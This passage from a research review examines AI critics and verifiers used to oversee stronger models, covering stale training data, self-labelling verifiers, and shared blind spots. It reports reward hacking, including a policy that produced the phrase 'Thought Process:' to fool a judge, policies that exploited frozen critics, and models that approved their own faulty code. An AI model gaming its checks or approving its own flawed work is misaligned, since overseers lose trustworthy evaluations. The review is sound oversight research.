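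Venkatkrishna and colleagues conclude that their verifiers are robust to stronger models, but their test on strong models left out near misses, which are more common among stronger models' faulty programs. A critic in use would face stronger models and more near misses together. The verifiers could also rely on one program being correct, so they couldn't fail by approving everything, as many weak critics do.

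The small loss on stronger programmers also does not prove a mismatch, because the test sets used different problems and there was no control verifier trained on the strong models' programs. The strong models were only 5 to 13 points better than the weak ones on a separate coding benchmark, so a larger jump in ability might cause a larger loss.

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) included a different control, an untrained version of their verifier. The verifier reads a bug report, writes a test, and rejects any proposed fix that fails the test. They trained Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to write tests that reject faulty fixes. They then kept the bug reports the same but took the faulty fixes from sources increasingly unlike those in training. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows the share of the untrained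 verifier's misses that training eliminated.

| Source of the faulty fixes | Untrained verifier's recall | Trained verifier's recall | Misses eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors of types used in training | 72% | 91% | 68% |
| Planted errors of other types | 64% | 84% | 56% |
| Errors written by a model not used in training | 58% | 79% | 50% |
| Real failed fixes by other systems | 51% | 74% | 47% |

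The trained verifier's recall fell by 17 points from the first row to the last, which Mohsin and colleagues attribute to the shift away from its training data. But that shift can't explain the untrained verifier's 21-point drop, so most of the decline probably comes from errors that were harder to catch.

Training eliminated about two thirds of the misses on familiar errors but just under half of those on real failed fixes, which suggests that a mismatch remains. The trained verifier accepted 76% to 80% of correct fixes in all four conditions, so it was not simply rejecting more of everything.

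Mohsin and colleagues also varied which model wrote the training errors. Verifiers trained against errors from an ordinary model of their own size detected 71% of new errors on unseen bug reports. Those trained against errors from Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, detected 85%, although they did worse during training because the errors were harder. This comparison is nearly a controlled test, and it supports the hypothesis if both groups were tested on the same kind of new errors. However, the errors were planted, rather than made by models trying to write correct code.

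### What process reward models pick up

Process reward models can inherit a bias from their labels as well as from their examples. Developers often label a step by having a model continue from it several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) notes that a weak model may fail from a step that a stronger model could continue successfully. A critic trained on the weak model's labels would then score the step too low, which produces false alarms instead of missed errors. The paper reports that a reward model trained on a weaker model's data still helped to choose among a stronger model's answers, but it also reports reward hacking, where bad answers get high scores.

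These critics also learn patterns unrelated to errors, such as solution length. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) compared two reward models, one trained on solutions by a Mistral model and the other on longer solutions by a DeepSeek model. A search for answers used nearly twice as many tokens when guided by the second reward model.

Results with reasoning models are mixed. According to *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025), separate process reward models gave DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B little or no benefit, and sometimes did worse than a simple majority vote. But in *VersaPRM* (2025), a reward model trained on many subjects slightly improved DeepSeek-R1's results on law questions. Strong models leave less room for improvement, so a small gain doesn't show that the critic's training was out of date. The drop in scores from ProcessBench to Hard2Verify doesn't settle the question either.

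Critics can do worse on unfamiliar problems even if the policy is no stronger. In Yu, Li and Wang's *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), verifiers guided 7-billion-parameter models step by step through maths problems. With 32 solutions per problem, the share of the hardest problems with at least one correct solution was 24 percentage points lower under guided search than under unguided sampling. The gap grew to 33 points when the training data for both verifier and policy left out problems of that difficulty, so the verifier may not be responsible for the whole increase.

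Training on more varied errors seems to help. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a reward model against a second model that kept learning to produce errors the first would miss. Their reward model raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 points over the best existing one, and by 5.3 points on tasks unlike those in training.

A check may transfer better to other models if it tests what the task requires instead of how a particular model fails. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) describes small Python programs that check a model's answers. These programs were developed on GPT-4.1's outputs and often worked well on another model's outputs, though some transferred only weakly and a few brought no gain.

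### Planted bugs and natural ones

The errors in a critic's training data can come from people instead of a model. For CriticGPT in 2024, McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The programmers could consult a critic while they worked, and the researchers told them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably subtler.

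The team replaced the assisting critic twice during the months of data collection. Many of the bugs were therefore ones that ChatGPT tended to miss, and many others were ones an early CriticGPT missed. The training data changed with the critic's weaknesses as the critic improved, but not with the changing errors of a policy.

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on natural bugs, which human raters had already found in ChatGPT's answers. These were easier for people to spot and less severe than the planted bugs. The basic version of CriticGPT did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, as the hypothesis predicts.

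Training still helped despite the mismatch. On natural bugs, basic CriticGPT was less thorough than the production version of ChatGPT, which had much more training. But it had higher recall and precision than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. A search procedure that produced longer critiques improved CriticGPT's results on both kinds of bug.

Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, even on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters without a known bug to refer to often disagreed about which critique was better. Knowing what the error was seems to have mattered more than training on errors typical of the policy.

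CriticGPT also found flaws in answers unlike its training data. The team ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with its critique. In 24% of these reviews, they agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

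The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged. They also don't show how many flaws CriticGPT missed. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same pretrained model, so none of these tests involved a stronger policy.

Later work tried to make artificial errors more natural. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked coding agents to add features to existing software and kept the bugs the agents introduced by accident. Code-repair agents trained on these bugs performed 2% better than those trained on other collections, with half as many examples.

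Training data that covers the right types of error may still not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), artificial multiplication mistakes included at least 95% of the mistakes that three open models actually made, but training on the artificial mistakes did not teach the models to correct themselves. Correcting an error requires more than noticing it, so the result applies only partly to critics.

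### From benchmarks to real use

Developers often train critics for coding agents on benchmarks, where tests show whether each attempt succeeded. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such critics work on real requests to OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. The paper's critics, built from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, read the record of an agent's run and predict how likely it is that the run succeeded, but they don't locate errors.

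In real use there were no tests to define success, so Wang and colleagues judged runs by whether the project accepted the agent's changes and by how much of the agent's code survived in the final version. They measured each critic by the chance that it would score a successful run above an unsuccessful one, where guessing gives 0.5. Critics trained only on benchmark runs got 0.48 for acceptance and 0.45 for survival. The best critic trained with real runs reached 0.69 for survival, but two others reached only 0.51 and 0.54.

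The benchmark-trained critic was weak even on SWE-bench, a benchmark similar to the one it had trained on. On tasks where some of eight runs succeeded and others failed, the run it picked was correct 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. The move away from benchmarks therefore can't fully explain its failure in real use.

The measure of success also changed, from whether code passed tests to whether users kept it. Users may delete code that passes every test because they wanted something else, or keep faulty code because nobody noticed the fault. The result therefore shows that benchmark-trained critics poorly predict which code users keep, but not that they miss real bugs.

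In a small test from the same study, Wang and colleagues had critics choose among four runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, separately, among four by the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. A critic trained only to predict success beat random choice by 7.0 points on Sonnet's runs but did 8.1 points worse than random on Opus's. The best of the critics that also learned to recognize 24 features of a run, such as insufficient testing or a misunderstood request, beat random choice by 3.9 points on Sonnet's runs and 2.6 on Opus's.

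This fits the hypothesis that a critic can rely on cues that don't carry over to a stronger model. It also suggests that learning what went wrong helps a critic rely less on those cues. But each comparison covered at most 148 tasks, so the 8.1-point loss on Opus's runs is 12 tasks or fewer.

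## Can a critic be updated as fast as the policy improves?

Training a critic on the policy's newest mistakes should restore any recall it lost because its examples were out of date. But someone has to find those mistakes first, and people take longer as the mistakes get subtler, so updates that depend on human reviewers will fall behind. A critic that labels its own training data can be updated fast enough, but it may learn nothing about the errors it already misses.

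With DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, Shao and colleagues tried to get the speed without this drawback. They trained a proof-writing policy and a verifier in alternating rounds, and eventually had the verifier label its own training data by checking each new proof many times.

### Rewarding real objections

The team collected 17,503 problems from maths contests and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's problems and predict the expert's score. If the expert's score is *s* and the verifier's is *s′*, the reward is

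1 − |*s′* − *s*|,

as long as the response follows the required format. Giving 0.5 to a proof that the expert scored 0 therefore earns half the reward.

This formula doesn't account for the verifier's list of problems, so the team added meta-verification. Experts rated the verifier's analyses on whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. The team trained a meta-verifier to predict these ratings, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted rating. The verifier then received little or no reward for a correct score backed by an invented flaw.

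Meta-verification raised the average rating of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 but left the accuracy of its proof scores unchanged. The ratings may overstate the improvement in the analyses, because they came from the meta-verifier and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it.

Kong and colleagues also found some benefit to error recall. They trained one verifier with a reward for correct verdicts and another with a reward that also covered its reasons. The first rejected 67.3% of flawed proofs and the second 72.1%, with false alarm rates of about 34% for both. The test set contained only 94 proofs, so the difference amounts to fewer than five. Their meta-verifier's task was easier than DeepSeek's because it could compare each analysis with an expert's notes on the same proof.

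DeepSeekMath-V2 also trained the policy to check its own work. When asked to write and assess a proof in one response, the policy tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore based the policy's reward on both the verifier's score for the proof (weighted 0.76) and the quality of the self-assessment (weighted 0.24).

A policy earns nothing for presenting a fatally flawed proof as perfect if the verifier detects the flaw, but it can earn 0.24 for describing the flaw accurately. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment can earn 1, but so can a flawed proof that both the policy and the verifier rate as perfect.

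In each round, the team trained the verifier first, then used it as the starting point for the policy. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined the previous round's checking and proof-writing skills. The critic therefore starts with much of the mathematics the policy has learned, but it still needs labelled examples of the policy's new errors.

### Labelling proofs without people

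At first, experts labelled the new proofs with the help of several analyses by the verifier. Shao and colleagues noticed that more analyses made it likelier that at least one would catch a real flaw, and that judging a reported flaw is easier than finding one. They used these two observations to automate the labels:

1. The verifier analyses each proof *n* times.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the system runs *m* meta-verifications. The analysis is valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
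3. If at least *k* valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid problem, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose *n* is 8, *m* is 5 and *k* is 2. Four proofs might then fare as follows:

| Proof | The eight analyses | Meta-verification | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
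| A | Two score it 0, six score it 1 | Confirms both objections | 0 |
| B | One scores it 0, seven score it 1 | Confirms the objection | None (discarded or sent to an expert) |
| C | One scores it 0.5, seven score it 1 | Rejects the objection | 1 |
| D | All eight score it 1 | Has nothing to check | 1 |

Proof A shows how the verifier can learn from its own labels. Six of the eight analyses missed the flaw, but the label is still right, and training on it should make the verifier more likely to catch such a flaw in a single attempt. Proof D shows how this can fail. The proof gets a 1 if it is correct, but also if it contains an error that all eight analyses missed, in which case the verifier learns to approve the error.

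Which of these effects is stronger depends on how often the verifier detects an error. Suppose each attempt independently has a 30% chance of catching a certain flaw, and meta-verification never fails. With the settings above, the flawed proof gets the right label in 74% of cases, no label in 20%, and a 1 in only 6%. If the chance per attempt is 5%, the proof gets the right label in 6% of cases and a 1 in 66%. Most labels for that kind of flaw would then train the verifier to accept it.

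With eight attempts, the threshold is a chance of about 14% per attempt. With 64 attempts, it falls to about 2%, so more computation makes it possible to catch subtler errors. But a model tends to miss the same errors on each attempt, so extra attempts help less than calculated here.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they give no figure. Overall agreement could be high even if most of the subtlest errors were mislabelled, because such errors may affect only a small share of proofs.

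Kong and colleagues' 2026 results suggest how large the problem could be. Their final verifier, which learned from about 2,000 expert annotations, checked each proof eight times and accepted it only if it passed every time. This raised error recall from 77% to 85%, so 15% of the flawed proofs still passed. DeepSeek's rule would give those proofs a 1. The 15% figure comes from the same small test set and a different verifier, so it is only a rough guide to DeepSeek's labels.

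Wrong labels of this kind may do more harm than random ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that random reward errors average out over training, whereas a test that always passes the same faulty program keeps rewarding it. But in the paper's experiment with leaky tests for code, the policy still improved, and it did not collect more of these undeserved rewards as training went on.

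*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of experiments that train policies on faulty rewards, concludes that the danger depends on whether the policy can find an output that triggers the error. In one case the policy found such an output, and 94% of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. Retraining the verifier on its own mistaken approvals adds another risk, because each round could make the mistake harder to undo.

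### Who graded the results

Mathematicians graded DeepSeekMath-V2's results on competition problems. The system started with 64 proofs of each problem, analysed each proof 64 times, and revised the best ones over up to 16 rounds. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam. Its Putnam score was 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90.

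DeepSeek's experts also graded the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. On the basic half, the model outperformed DeepMind's DeepThink, which had reached gold-medal level at the olympiad, and it was competitive with DeepThink on the advanced half.

These grades are good evidence about the policy but weaker evidence about the verifier. Proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and when the system didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof, as we would hope a good critic would. But it fell short on only four of these 24 competition problems, which is too few to estimate what fraction of errors the verifier catches.

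The system's own verifier graded two other experiments. In the first, DeepSeekMath-V2 outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at Chinese high-school competition level. The comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2 because only it was trained to score well with this kind of verifier. In the second, its proofs of shortlisted olympiad problems scored higher after up to seven rounds of self-correction, and the proofs it rated best scored higher than its average proof. This shows that the policy learned to match the verifier's judgments, but both could have been wrong about the same proofs.

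Shao and colleagues don't report the error recall of successive verifiers or compare the updated verifiers with one frozen after the first round. Their results show that the whole system can write excellent proofs, but not how much updating the verifier helped.

### Other sources of truth

Other methods also update the critic without an expert labelling every output, but each relies on something outside the critic to decide which criticisms are right.

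*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, published in August 2026, rewards the critic for advice that works. The policy writes a draft and revises it in response to each of four critiques. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, judges whether each critique named a real weakness, whether the policy followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. The policy learns to prefer the improved versions to its first drafts.

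*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a critic against the policy. The critic proposes one way an output is likely to fail, such as a false claim in a biography or an input that breaks a program, and an outside validator checks it. The critic is rewarded if the failure is real, and the policy is rewarded if it isn't. To be fully correct, an output must pass every possible check, which is the same as passing the one it is most likely to fail. A good enough critic can therefore replace a long list of checks with one.

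*Enabling Scalable Oversight via Self-Evolving Critic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, January 2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B on its own critiques of maths solutions. The model wrote each critique while looking at a correct solution to the same problem, and also wrote a corrected version of the solution it was criticizing. The team kept the critique only if the model judged the correction to be right. They then trained the model to produce these critiques without seeing the correct solution.

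| Method | What decides whether a criticism is right | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* | A larger model's judgement | Policy's writing score | 72.3 | 76.7 |
| Wu and colleagues, biographies | Wikipedia | Share of the policy's facts that are correct | 65.3% | 88.9% |
| Wu and colleagues, code | Test cases | Policy's average score on programming benchmarks | 55.1 | 56.6 |
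| Tang and colleagues | Known answers and correct solutions | Critic's F1 for locating and correcting errors | 37.8 | 45.0 |

Only the last row measures the critic directly. The other three show that the policy improved, but that may be due more to having a critic at all than to updating it.

For writing, updating the critic seems to account for a small part of the gain. Training a critic once and then keeping it fixed raised the score to 76.0, and alternating updates to the critic and policy added another 0.8 points. Some of those 0.8 points may come from training the policy on its own more recent drafts, which the alternating version also did. In a blind test, human readers preferred the alternating version's text for 36 of 50 prompts and the other version's for five. The judge's rankings also mostly matched those of Claude Opus 4.8, though both models could be wrong.

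The same paper also tests how well a critic trained for one policy advises another. The researchers trained three critics from the same starting model, each for a different policy, and used each critic to improve Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's writing score rose by 3.6 points with its own critic, 2.8 with the critic trained for the smaller Qwen3-4B, and 2.3 with the one trained for Llama-3.2-3B. The critics trained for weaker policies thus produced roughly two thirds to three quarters of the gain from Qwen3-8B's own critic. The test measured how useful the advice was, so error recall might suffer more or less.

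Wu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a critic needs updating. When they froze the code critic, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. With updates, the share stayed above 39%, even though that critic faced a better policy. Li and colleagues' frozen critics may have given poor advice from the start, but here the same critic got worse results as the policy changed. Part of the fall could still be because the policy's code had fewer bugs to find.

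The biographies show how a policy can adapt to a frozen critic. Late in training, about 19% of the facts that the frozen critic flagged as suspicious were wrong, compared with about 40% for the updated critic. In tests of the resulting policies, about 18% of all facts were wrong in both cases. The frozen critic was therefore little better than picking facts at random, while the updated critic was about twice as good as chance.

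Even so, the policy trained with the frozen critic had a slightly larger share of correct facts, 82.5% against 81.7%. It did this by writing less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. It also made fewer false claims, so whether it is worse depends on whether the reader prefers more correct facts or fewer false ones.

The validator matters at least as much as the updates. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the policy was slightly less accurate after training than before.

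Tang and colleagues' method depends on problems with known answers, although they describe it as working without external supervision. When the training critiques were written without a correct solution for reference, the critic's F1 levelled off at about 39 instead of reaching 45. The source of the flawed solutions made little difference. With 10,000 training examples, F1 stayed between 39 and 41 whether the solutions came from seven models or one.

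The gain was smallest on solutions that the model had written itself, which matter most for keeping pace. The share of these that ended up correct after criticism rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. New training data also became scarcer as the problems got harder. The model approved 92% of its critiques for school-level problems but only 27% for olympiad problems, so a critic updated this way learns mostly from problems it already handles well.

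### Too slow and too fast

How often a critic needs updating depends partly on how hard the policy trains against it. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), the critic gives a numerical score instead of a written objection, and the policy adjusts its answers to raise that score. The policy learned to exploit every frozen critic within a few hundred updates, and better initial training did not help the critic. Retraining the critic on the policy's own outputs after every step kept its scores realistic. On one number puzzle, though, one of two critic designs fell behind despite these updates, and the policy began to worsen.

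Updating the critic at every step also has a drawback, because the same answer can earn a different reward from one step to the next. *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for training models to reason about audio, uses the policy as its own critic but replaces the critic with the current policy only at fixed intervals. The reward stays consistent between replacements, and the critic is never more than one interval out of date.

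Joint training can also make the critic's job too easy. *V1* (2026) trains one model to write programs and to judge pairs of them, with tests deciding which programs are correct. The paper describes a loop in which the model writes empty programs because it can easily recognize them as wrong and earn the reward for judging well. Error recall would then be nearly perfect, but the policy would be useless. The loop can arise if the critic is trained on pairs in which both programs are wrong.

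### When the policy catches up with the expert

Some critics learn from examples of expert work instead of from known errors. In the simplest version, the critic sees one answer and guesses whether an expert or the policy wrote it. The critic earns a reward for guessing correctly, and the policy earns one when the critic mistakes its answer for an expert's.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) points out that a critic trained to tell expert answers from the policy's becomes less accurate as the policy improves. If experts and the policy contribute equally many answers, and an expert is three times as likely as the policy to give a certain answer, the critic's best guess about the source of that answer is right 75% of the time. As the policy approaches the expert, that figure falls to 50%. The critic's guesses are then random, and so is the policy's reward. Updating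 the critic doesn't help because there is no longer any difference to detect.

Cai and colleagues' solution is to show the critic an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question and let it declare a tie. In their main maths experiment, the critic received 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, so picking an answer had a higher expected reward only when the critic was more than 55% sure. The policy received 1 if the critic preferred its answer and 0.6 for a tie. When the two answers are equally good, the policy gets a steady reward instead of a random one.

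On maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 41.3% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 36.9% when the critic judged answers one at a time, and to 38.6% when it compared them but couldn't declare a tie. Training with a program that checked the final answers gave 50.9%, so the critic was still much less effective than a reliable check.

When the critic was updated only on the latest answers, the policy returned to old errors that the critic no longer caught, and accuracy fell to 35.4%. To prevent this, half of the critic's training examples came from a store of all the policy's past answers, so that it trained on old errors as well as new ones.

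Ties make the policy's training more stable but provide no signal for improving it. The critic eventually declared a tie in about 70% of cases, although the policy solved only 41% of the test problems. Since the expert answers in this experiment were the correct final answers, the critic was probably rating many wrong answers as equal to right ones. When an expert's work contains a flaw, a critic trained this way isn't trained to flag the flaw if the policy copies it.

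## Do the critic and the policy share blind spots?

A critic can get better at finding errors in general and still miss the ones its policy makes. Suppose a model has learned that every fourth year is a leap year. It will write a calendar program that treats 1900 as a leap year, and a copy of the model will approve it. A critic from another company could make the same mistake if it learned from similar text.

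A critic may miss an error because it shares a blind spot with the policy or because the error is hard for any critic to find. A stronger critic may catch a hard error, but a shared blind spot calls for a critic that makes different mistakes. The two causes are difficult to tell apart in practice, because most critics, whoever trained them, struggle to find a strong policy's errors.

### Measuring whether two models fail alike

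Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy predicts. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

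Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question, based on the probabilities they assign to the options. Two models that make different mistakes on a question therefore count as disagreeing. Expected agreement is the same chance for two unrelated models of the same accuracy, whose wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right 64% of the time and give the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they agree 80% of the time, their CAPA is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or 0.42. Models with unrelated errors would score 0, and models that always agree with full confidence would score 1.

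Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both sets of questions tested. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. In one case, models from two developers with no publicly stated link gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

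Faulty answer keys could exaggerate this trend, because two good models that both give the right answer will seem to share a mistake if the key is wrong. But faulty keys are unlikely to explain everything. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On some of these the models all chose the same option, but on others their answers were spread about as widely as would be expected by chance.

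Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge written answers from a range of models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. The relationship was weaker but still present for every judge after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

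The judges could have let shared errors through even without favouring similar models as such. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own judgement of what is correct, so it will tend to approve any answer it would have given itself, including wrong ones.

Differences between models can also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues tested weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model (here 7 to 9 billion parameters) learns from the labels of a weaker one (1 to 3 billion). Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the weaker models' 79.2%. They gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes were less alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. If the same is true of critique, a weak critic whose mistakes differ from the policy's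 could be more useful than its ability suggests.

### Reviewing one's own work

Lu and colleagues (2025) compared how well 37 models checked their own answers, answers from models in the same family, and answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but a slightly smaller share from other families. Training models to reason also made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

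Some of this pattern would appear even without shared blind spots. A strong model checking its own work has to find a strong model's errors, whereas the models in other families are weaker on average, so their errors are easier to find.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had models choose between their own answer and another model's. Strong models usually chose their own answer, and they were usually right to. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. Weaker models made this mistake less often.

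A judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, and might then choose the same wrong answer from any model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and Nguyen (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raise this objection and compare such choices with ones where neither answer is the judge's own. With a critic, though, the error gets through whatever the cause.

Some current coding models accept their own faulty code more often than other models' faulty code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, collected 109 faulty implementations from each of ten models, along with a correct implementation of each request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all the code without being told which model wrote it. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 each accepted 68% to 82% of their own faulty code but only 37% to 52% of other models' faulty code. Claude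 Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. The differences were smaller for Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. The other four models accepted nearly all faulty code, with no clear difference between their own and other models'.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best programmer of the ten, so its errors may have been subtler. This explanation is less convincing for the GPT models, which were not the strongest programmers. But the GPT models also rejected less of their own correct code (14% to 34%) than of other models' correct code (45% to 61%). They were poor at telling correct code from incorrect code, whether it was their own or another model's. Each model may interpret a request in a particular way and tend to reject code that follows a different interpretation, whether or not the code works.

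The way the faulty code was collected also made the test harder for self-review. The agents usually submitted code after it passed their own tests, so they had already missed the errors once.

### Where self-review does as well

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code and had to submit either the original program or a new version. The table shows the share of final programs that passed all the tests.

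| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failed programs, and Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 26 of them. GPT-5.5 was therefore capable of avoiding most of its errors and needed only a second attempt. Claude could have fixed more because it is more capable, not because it has different blind spots. Of the ten programs that Claude got wrong, each reviewer fixed three. GPT-5.5's review made Claude's results worse overall because it broke 13 working programs, while Claude's self-review broke three. A weaker reviewer from another company can thus be worse than self-review even if it finds as many errors.

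*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found no significant difference between self-review and review by GPT-5.4 on 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Claude reviewed the work in a new session, without access to the conversation in which it had written it. Claude had the higher F1 score on code (40.7 against 37.2), but GPT-5.4 scored much higher on documents (42.1 against 24.5). Claude had planted the errors itself, so they were not necessarily ones it would overlook, and the comparison probably makes self-review look better than it would on Claude's natural mistakes.

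An outside reviewer's apparent advantage can depend on whether minor objections count. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), Dong tested reviewers on 110 faulty programs by Claude Haiku 4.5, all of which had passed the tests the reviewers could see. Each reviewer read each program eight times. GPT-5.6 Terra raised at least one serious objection to 30.0% of the faulty programs and 16.0% of correct ones. A stronger model from Anthropic, the company behind Haiku, did so for about 4% of the faulty programs and 3.3% of correct ones. But when Dong counted minor objections too, the Anthropic model flagged more of the faulty programs than GPT-5.6 Terra (59.1% against 34.5%) and more of the correct ones (34.0% against 19.3%). The Anthropic model rarely rated its objections as serious.

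### What several critics miss together

Using several critics could reduce the number of missed errors. If each critic misses 30% of errors and their misses are independent, three critics together miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

Now suppose that a tenth of all errors are invisible to every critic. Each critic still misses 30 errors in 100, but 10 of these are the invisible ones, so it misses 20 of the 90 visible errors, or 22%. If those misses are independent, three critics together miss about 1 of the 90 visible errors and all 10 invisible ones, or about 11% of all errors.

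| Number of critics | Errors missed if all misses are independent | Errors missed if a tenth are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10.0% |

Adding critics never brings the second figure below 10%, and it increases false alarms. If each critic wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs, independently of the others, three critics together will flag 27% of them and five will flag 41%.

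Comparing the critics' findings doesn't reveal the invisible errors either. In this example, two critics each find 70 errors, and 54 of these are the same. A standard way to estimate the total is to multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap, which gives about 90 errors. This estimate leaves out the 10 errors that neither critic can detect.

Measurements show a similar shortfall. One reading by GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7% of Dong's faulty programs on average. Eight independent readings at that rate would have caught 60%, but the eight actual readings caught 30%. Adding two more model families, for 20 readings in all, raised the share of faulty programs caught to 48%, but the share of correct programs flagged also rose, to 36%. After 40 readings by six families, 32 of the 110 faulty programs remained unflagged.

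Two AI models reviewed those 32 programs afterwards and judged that for 25 of them, the written instructions did not settle what the program should do. The hidden tests expected one behaviour, but a reviewer had no way to know which. A different model given the same instructions would also lack the information needed to find these errors, so not all 32 programs are evidence of shared blind spots.

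Mixing models can still help. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have found about 64%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so some of the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

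Requiring a majority of critics to agree can cancel the benefit of using different models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The majority answer was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Majority voting among a mixed panel of critics could therefore hide errors, just as it can across repeated runs of one critic.

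### Separating the critic without changing the model

A critic can share the policy's weights and still find errors the policy missed. OpenAI's code reviewer relies on this, because the same underlying model writes the code. The task also matters. DeepSeekMath-V2 overrated its proofs when it had to write and assess them in the same response.

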